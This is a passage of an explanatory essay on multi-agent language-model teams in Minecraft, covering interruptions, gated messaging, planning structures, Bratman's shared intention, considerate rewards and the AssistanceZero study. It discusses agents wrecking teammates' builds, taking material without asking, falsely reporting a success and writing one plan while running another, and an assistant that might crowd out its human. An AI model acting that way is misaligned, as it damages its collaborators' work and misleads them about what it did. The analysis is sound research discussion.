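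Suppose an agent is running a program that clears 400 positions at two blocks a second, and each planning call to the model takes five seconds. If a teammate's warning arrives just after a call has begun, it has to wait for the next one. The agent then stops within about ten seconds of the warning, after removing about 20 more blocks. If the agent had to finish the program first, it could remove up to 400, with no version history to restore them from.

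The agent still needs to know that the floor matters. A central memory updates every agent's position, inventory and surroundings about once a second, and after each plan the model sends the team a message about what its agent observes. But the published records of an agent's surroundings list only the types of nearby blocks, not who placed them. The memory stores what every agent has done, but an agent's prompt includes only its own current action. If no teammate mentions the floor, the agent may take it for more stone and keep digging.

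Interruptions could also cause damage. If an agent stops after digging out a wrong block but before placing the right one, it leaves a hole, and the next plan may not include filling it.

Li and colleagues found that both parallel planning and the central memory contributed to results in boss fights. In their material-collection tasks, three agents gathered a set of diamond armour in 13.7 minutes on average, compared with 28.3 for one agent, but three were barely faster than one at making iron tools. None of these tasks required agents to preserve a building. For construction, the guard against unread messages that Paliskara and colleagues tested may be a better model, since it acts before damage occurs.

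### Fewer messages

Agents can keep their information current without talking more. In *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game* (Jian, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents solved small problems alone and contacted teammates only when it seemed worthwhile. Each agent kept a private record of its inventory, work zone, current task and recent actions. The software updated this record only with results it had verified, which should prevent some of the false memories seen in MINDcraft's summaries.

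When an agent got stuck, the software calculated a score:

*S* = *w*₁*C* + *w*₂*R* + *w*₃*I* − *w*₄*L* − *w*₅*H*

*C* is how critical the blocked step is, *R* how much a teammate could help, *I* how much other work would suffer, *L* how easily the agent could solve the problem alone, and *H* how often it had already asked. Each ranges from 0 to 3, and the *w*s are weights. The agent carried on alone if the score was low and sent a request in a fixed format if it was high. A language model decided the cases in between.

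Jian and colleagues added this method to both MINDcraft and VillagerAgent. The table shows, as a percentage, how closely the finished buildings matched their blueprints. In the harder tasks, each agent had only some of the necessary materials.

| System | Ordinary tasks | With the method | Harder tasks | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINDcraft | 31.1 | 35.7 | 21.5 | 32.8 |
| VillagerAgent | 36.5 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 34.6 |

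On the harder MINDcraft tasks, the average number of messages fell from 78 to 11. Separating private records from public messages without controlling when agents could talk raised the score only to 23.3, so most of the gain depended on choosing which problems to share. Jian and colleagues designed a quarter of these tasks so that an agent could solve the problem alone, which favours their approach, but the gains on ordinary tasks suggest the improvement isn't due only to the test's design.

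The method could still increase undoing. An agent short of material tries to craft it, then smelt it, then collect it nearby, before making a new plan. If the nearest stone is in a teammate's wall, the agent may take it without asking.

### One planner or several?

Several of these systems put one agent in charge. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) predicts from the behaviour of computer networks that this should reduce conflicts and rewrites but make a team more vulnerable to slow members. The paper applies this to teams writing code, but the reasoning also fits construction.

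Yi and colleagues found signs of both effects in Minecraft. When the game paused for planning, teams with one planner outperformed negotiating teams in five of six comparisons. The exception was GPT-5.1 in boss fights, where negotiating teams won 40% of the time and centrally planned teams 28%. When the game kept running during planning, most runs failed under either arrangement, and agents often stood idle while the central planner waited for the model's output or a slower teammate's report.

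A third planner, which used handwritten rules and had complete information about the game, succeeded in 59% to 91% of runs, depending on the task. A central planner is therefore far more useful when it has complete information, although the handwritten rules also helped.

*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) describes the evidence from other kinds of work as contradictory, citing a study in which teams without a manager did better on four tests of common sense and social reasoning. In the paper's own experiment, managers can reject a worker's output and have it revised up to twice. For a written report, that means generating some extra text, but a foreman agent with the same power could order a correct wall to be torn down because it had misread the blueprint.

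A team can also share control of the plan. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) presents LATTE, a system in which agents build a dependency graph together and revise it as they work. A builder that found a missing dependency could add it immediately, whereas VillagerAgent's builders have to wait for the coordinator's next round. But any agent could also introduce a mistake into the shared plan.

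### Four agents without assigned roles

Faldor and colleagues' Gemini 4 Argon agents had no manager, regions or dependency graph during their 27-hour run against Minecraft's final boss, the Ender Dragon.

The agents still organised themselves quickly. Ten minutes after the first program ran, janesick proposed a division of labour. Within a minute another, auratian, answered with a different plan, and the team soon settled into roles. One agent gathered food and supplies, one looked for diamonds, one made tools and one prepared a portal to the next part of the game.

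The agents also learned from each other's mistakes. Nineteen minutes in, gyldenia warned the others about a quirk in the crafting software and explained how to avoid it. A function with that fix later appeared in 655 programs, written by all four agents. When one of auratian's programs wrongly reported a success, auratian withdrew the claim two minutes later.

The whole team sent only 229 messages while doing all this, about one every seven minutes. That fits the finding by Jian and colleagues that a team can coordinate without constant conversation, though the Gemini agents could also read each other's notes.

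Faldor and colleagues didn't tell the agents who should do what, but did give them general instructions to check the result of every action, record lessons in shared memory and report honestly. These habits address several of the reasons agents undo each other's work.

The run provides less evidence about protecting finished work. The agents built things the team needed, including shelters and a bridge across a lake of lava, and they patched the bridge when a monster blew a hole in it. But they had no blueprint to complete, and Faldor and colleagues didn't count how often agents damaged each other's structures. The agents also died 605 times, including 69 deaths to the dragon.

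Beating the game doesn't require a team, either. Faldor and colleagues cite a community project in which a single Claude Opus 5 agent killed the dragon at a higher difficulty, using 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. The Gemini team's success therefore shows that capable agents can organise themselves for a day, but they might have succeeded even if they had been careless with each other's buildings.

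### Ability or organisation?

CraftUtopia seems to suggest that teams need better organisation, while the Gemini run seems to suggest that they need better models. The two results are compatible because the tasks were so different. CraftUtopia's agents had to reproduce particular buildings, where one misplaced program can destroy hours of work. The Gemini agents could reach their goal by any legitimate route, and could often replace what they lost.

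Studies that changed one factor at a time are more informative. Chai and colleagues raised completion from 53% to 76% by changing how the agents were organised, with the same model throughout. When Dong and colleagues changed only the model, teams of two completed 8% of the blueprints with Gemini Pro, 23% with GLM-4 and 36% with GPT-4. Organisation and model both affect how much a team builds, but neither study shows how much of the improvement came from agents leaving each other's blocks alone.

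The two causes are also hard to separate. The Gemini agents were capable enough to create their own roles and rules, while Chai and colleagues warn that their rule check depends heavily on the model's reasoning and suits smaller models less well. The weakest models may also be the least able to draw a good dependency graph, even though they may need one most.

Separate regions could be an exception if the software enforced them. A digging command that worked only inside an agent's own region would protect a teammate's floor from a forgetful agent, a buggy program or a path-finder that digs shortcuts. The team would also need a supply of stone away from the building, and permission to cross boundaries for repairs. None of the systems described here is reported to have such a check.

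## What must an agent know or value to leave a partner's work standing?

Unless the software enforces boundaries, whether an agent leaves a teammate's floor intact depends on what the agent knows and what it is trying to achieve. Philosophers have studied a related question about people, namely what distinguishes doing something together from merely doing things in the same place.

### Painting the house

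The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential answer in a 1992 paper, *Shared Cooperative Activity*. According to Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, Bratman defines such activity by three features: the partners respond to each other's intentions and actions, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other.

Two people can both intend to paint the same house and still undo each other's work. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, one plans to paint the house green all over and the other plans to paint it purple all over. If both go ahead, each will cover the other's paint. The house stays painted throughout, so neither destroys anything that "paint the house" requires. Until they agree on a colour, they haven't settled which coat of paint they need.

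Bratman therefore requires their subplans to mesh. A subplan is one person's plan for carrying out the joint activity, and subplans mesh if it is possible to carry them all out, even if they differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives the example of two people washing dishes. If one plans to use a certain detergent and the other plans to use hot water, their subplans mesh as long as the first doesn't mind the temperature. They wouldn't mesh if the two insisted on different detergents.

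People seldom work out every detail before they start, so they have to keep their subplans compatible as they fill them in. Bratman asks each partner to intend this. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* point out, his account of shared intention seems to allow partners who intend to keep their subplans compatible but completely fail to do so.

The two builders who disagreed about where a five-block wall starts could both sincerely want compatible plans and still keep removing each other's end blocks. They also need to respond to each other, so that when the same block disappears a second time, one of them stops to find out why.

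### Knowing about a floor and intending it

Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, gives a set of conditions that he thinks are enough for two people to share an intention, such as travelling to Boston together:

1. Each intends that they travel together.
2. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention to do so, which rules out throwing the other person into the trunk of a car.
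3. Each intends that their subplans mesh and that they respond to each other along the way.
4. Each will keep this intention, other things equal, if and only if the other does.
5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

Together, the intentions on the list and an ordinary requirement of rationality, that a person's intentions be consistent, protect a partner's work. None of the intentions explicitly forbids wrecking it. But if I intend that we travel together, and your part is to get on the plane, it is inconsistent for me to hide your ticket.

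An agent's intentions give it a reason to leave a partner's work standing only if they include the partner's contribution. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, contrasts this with belief. Suppose an agent believes there is a stone floor on the site and considers digging it up. The belief alone gives it no reason not to dig, because it can change the belief afterwards. But if the agent intends that the team build a church, partly by means of that floor, digging it up conflicts with that intention, so other things being equal, the agent should rule it out.

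The difference helps explain why telling an agent about a partner's work is often not enough to protect it. The CooperBench agents that ignored what they had heard about a partner's code may have taken the information as a fact about the software, without treating the code as part of what they were trying to produce.

A lack of damage doesn't prove that agents are cooperating. Bratman imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue beside a stranger. All three avoid bumping into each other, but the stranger may be looking for a way to hold the friends up and not have found one. Agents that keep to separate regions of a building could be like this stranger. We couldn't infer from their record of leaving each other's walls alone what they would do if they had to share a region.

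Some philosophers think acting together requires more than compatible intentions. Margaret Gilbert, for example, argues that partners have obligations to each other. Bratman agrees that such obligations are common but denies that they are essential. He imagines a quartet of Ayn Rand fans who play together after insisting that they owe each other nothing. If he is right, a building agent can be a reliable partner without any concept of obligation to its teammate.

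### Joint commitments and SharedPlans

Computer scientists wanted definitions precise enough to use in programs. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate by following the rules of the road, with a group that has decided to drive somewhere as a convoy. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) argues that a team must be aware of the state of the group's effort and care about it, and defines joint commitment in a formal logic of belief, action and time.

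In the usual version of the theory, the members of a team are jointly committed to a condition *p* when they mutually believe that *p* isn't true yet and all want it to become true. Each must keep that goal until they mutually believe that *p* is true, that it is impossible, or that they no longer have a reason to want it. If one member privately learns that any of these holds, it must try to tell the others.

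The requirement to keep the goal gives a floor only limited protection. If the team is committed to "the floor is laid", that commitment ends once everyone knows the floor is there, and it doesn't forbid an agent from digging up the floor a minute later. A commitment to the whole church protects the floor better, because the finished church needs it. But this commitment still allows an agent to remove the floor and put it back before the end, since it requires only that the church be complete eventually. To protect the floor until then, the team has to commit to keeping it as well as laying it, much as a causal link in a plan protects a condition until a later step uses it.

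SharedPlans, another formal theory from the 1990s, covers the steps in between more fully. It distinguishes intending *to* do something from intending *that* something be the case. An agent intends to do its own steps and intends that its teammates be able to do theirs. Its intentions can't conflict, so it can't plan an action that would make a teammate's step impossible. For example, it can't plan to remove a floor on which a teammate still has to build walls. Once that step is done, the walls' protection has to come from the agent's intention that the whole building succeed.

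### Does this require too much knowledge?

One objection is that real agents know far less about each other than these theories assume. Mutual belief, like the common knowledge in Bratman's earlier account, requires both partners to believe the same thing and each to be in a position to know that the other knows it, that the other knows that they know it, and so on.

Agents can't establish common knowledge through messages that may go unread. Suppose one agent sends the message "the floor is finished" and its teammate reads it. The sender doesn't know that until it gets a reply. The teammate then doesn't know whether the reply arrived, and each further confirmation leaves its sender with the same doubt. In the shared orders that Paliskara and colleagues studied, the important message had often never reached the deciding agent.

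Bratman replies that much of what the partners intend can be implicit. Someone might consciously think only "we're doing this together" but be disposed to notice when they have let the other down, and to react with "oh darn it!" He also claims only that his conditions are sufficient for acting together, so other creatures might achieve the same coordination by other means. His later account requires only that the facts be largely out in the open. SharedPlans also allows for agents that only partly know how to do something.

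The TERMES robots leave each other's bricks in place without representing anyone's intentions, because they all follow rules designed to work together.

The objection is also weaker if the aim is only to keep a floor in place. The agent with the pickaxe then needs to know that the floor exists and that the team needs it. It doesn't need to know whether the floor's builder is aware that it knows this. That awareness becomes useful when the builder has to decide whether it is safe to walk away.

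A more serious gap, for anyone building such agents, is that these theories describe what a rational agent with the right intentions would do but don't explain how to produce one. A language-model agent can write that it will leave the floor alone and then run a program that clears the site.

### Rewarding an agent for what it leaves to others

One way to build in some regard for teammates is to make it part of the reward. Alamdari and colleagues proposed this in *Be Considerate* (2022). In its basic form, the agent's score is:

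score = α₁ × own reward + α₂ × Σ P(V) · V(s)

Here *s* is the state the agent leaves behind. Each V is one hypothesis about what another agent is trying to do, and V(s) is how well that agent could still expect to do starting from *s*. P(V) is the probability of the hypothesis, and the sum covers all hypotheses. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent cares about its own reward and about everyone else's prospects.

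In the earlier example of an agent that needs six stones, the wall costs it 6 steps and the quarry 18, and rebuilding the wall costs the teammate 24. Let *q* be the probability that the teammate still needs the wall, and set both weights to 1:

- **Wall:** −6 − 24*q*
- **Quarry:** −18

The agent goes to the quarry if *q* is more than 0.5. If α₂ is 2, *q* only has to be more than 0.25. An agent that cares more about its teammates therefore needs less evidence that a wall matters before it leaves the wall alone.

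When the agent is certain that the wall matters and the weights are equal, the two scores are −30 and −18, the same as the team's totals, and this reward favours the same choice as the difference reward. Unlike the difference reward, it requires only guesses about what others want, not a shared team score, so it could also apply to agents working for different people.

The method depends on how accurate those guesses are. If the designer's hypotheses about what the teammate is building are all indoor spaces, but the teammate is planning a courtyard, the agent could fill the courtyard with stone without lowering its score. Assigning some probability to every conceivable goal doesn't solve this, because almost any action would help with some goals and hurt others.

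A reward that depends only on the state at the end of the agent's task also fails to protect the wall before then. The agent can take six stones from the wall and return them before it finishes, even if a teammate needs to stand on the wall in the meantime.

### An assistant that has to work out the plan

An agent can learn what its partner wants by watching, instead of starting with a fixed list of guesses. This is the idea behind an assistance game, in which a human and an AI assistant act in the same environment and share the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. The assistant does well only if the human's real goal is met, so it has a reason to learn it.

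Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built such a game in a simplified version of Minecraft. A human has to build a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The two can't talk, so the assistant has to infer the plan from what the human does.

The reward is based on the building's edit distance from the plan, which is the number of block placements and removals needed to match it. An action earns +1 if it reduces that distance by one and −1 if it increases it by one, so an agent loses a point for breaking a correct block, regardless of who placed it.

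A wrong placement creates work in the same way. If the assistant puts stone where the plan has empty space, somebody has to remove it. If the plan has wood there, somebody has to remove the stone and then place the wood, which takes two actions instead of one.

If the assistant considered only the immediate reward, it would place a block whenever it was more than 50% sure the block was right. If the block has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward for placing it is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* is more than one half.

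Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Early in training, most of the assistant's placements were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the human's plan from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs at each position and predicts the human's next action. A search then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions.

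The table shows how several assistants performed with a simulated human trained to imitate real players. The last column gives the share of the finished house that the assistant contributed, and a negative number means the assistant hurt the build more than it helped.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Human's actions | Assistant's contribution (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard version | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
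| PPO, worst version | 62.4 | 206 | −14.4 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |

The worst assistant earned rewards only for its own actions, and its training also encouraged it to place blocks and predict the plan. With its help, the simulated human took slightly more actions than it did alone and ended up with less of the house built. Other versions that were also rewarded only for their own actions did much better, so that reward can't fully explain the result. But Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from doing something to do it itself.

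In a separate test, AssistanceZero's contribution fell from about 25% to roughly zero without its memory, the part of the network that carries information from one step to the next. Its input also included which player had last placed or broken a block at each position, information that a MINDcraft agent has to remember or ask for.

### Results with people

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested an assistant with 16 people. Each person built the same house five times. The first build was for practice, and the other four were done in random order alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an experienced human player. Like the AI assistants, the human player couldn't see the plan.

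People rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human helper. They also needed significantly fewer placements and removals with AssistanceZero than on their own. The study had few participants, but each tried all four arrangements, which makes the comparison more reliable than one between four separate groups.

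Participants were especially impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high. When the human broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the others itself.

In the five-block wall example, each agent treated the other's removal of a block as damage and repaired it. An assistant that instead took the removal as evidence about the plan would leave the block out, and the cycle would stop.

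There are good reasons not to expect the same results from a team of language-model builders. Players in this version of the game had unlimited blocks, so the assistant had no reason to take stone from a wall. The human was also always the one who knew the plan. If two agents each assume that the other knows the right plan, they might both switch at the same moment and still be following different plans. The total number of human actions also combines new building with repairs, so it doesn't show how often people had to fix the assistant's work.

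A builder could infer a teammate's subplan from the teammate's actions. Even if both agents have the blueprint, one may not know why the other has stacked dirt beside a tower. Seeing the teammate climb it would be good evidence that the dirt should stay for now.

### When the partner's block is a mistake

An agent that never changed its partner's work would also leave every mistake in place, even if it saw that its partner had placed a block that sticks out of a wall meant to be flat.

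An agent can intend its subplans to mesh with its partner's and still remove a block the partner placed. If the partner placed it by accident, the block isn't part of anyone's plan, and removing it helps the partner. But if the partner placed the block on purpose, perhaps after reading the blueprint differently, the two subplans conflict, and the partners should settle the disagreement. Quietly removing the block would be like Bratman's example of a traveller who tricks another into taking the train when the other wants to drive.

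The partner may also have changed the plan for a good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Abraham Roth's view that one participant might have the authority to change a shared intention when circumstances change. The others must then accept the change unless they think there has been a mistake. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't help when each agent thinks the other is mistaken, as the two wall builders did.

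With a considerate reward, how an agent treats a partner's misplaced block depends on how it guesses what the partner wants. If it guesses from the blueprint, it will expect the partner to be better off without the block. If it guesses only from what the partner has done, it may conclude that the partner wants a block there and preserve the mistake.

In the assistance game, the assistant would gain a point on average by breaking the block if it were certain of a mistake, and it would break even at 50%. Suppose the human misplaces one block in 20. Suppose also that 80% of misplaced blocks stick out from a wall, but only 2% of correct ones do. The probability that this block is a mistake is:

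(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 68%

If a human places a block that sticks out, and correct blocks rarely do, the block is probably a mistake and the assistant should remove it. If the human likes decoration, so that 10% of correct blocks stick out, the probability of a mistake falls to about 30% and the assistant should leave the block alone. To judge this, the assistant needs a realistic idea of how often people make mistakes. An assistant trained only with a simulated human that built perfectly would have no reason to learn that a human's block could be wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues found that assistants trained with near-optimal simulated humans did worst, although they didn't test whether this was the reason.

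The 50% threshold is too low for most building sites, because replacing a block usually takes more work than removing one and agents can usually ask their partners. Suppose that removing a correct block wastes five steps, one to remove it and four for the partner to fetch and place another, and that asking the partner takes the equivalent of one step. If the partner's answer is reliable, the agent should ask first unless it is more than 80% sure that the block is wrong.

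Even an agent that is sure its partner has made a mistake should tell the partner, as the theory of joint commitments would suggest for any discovery that affects the goal. If the partner has misread the blueprint by one position and is laying a row of 20 blocks, silently removing the first block won't stop it from misplacing the other 19.
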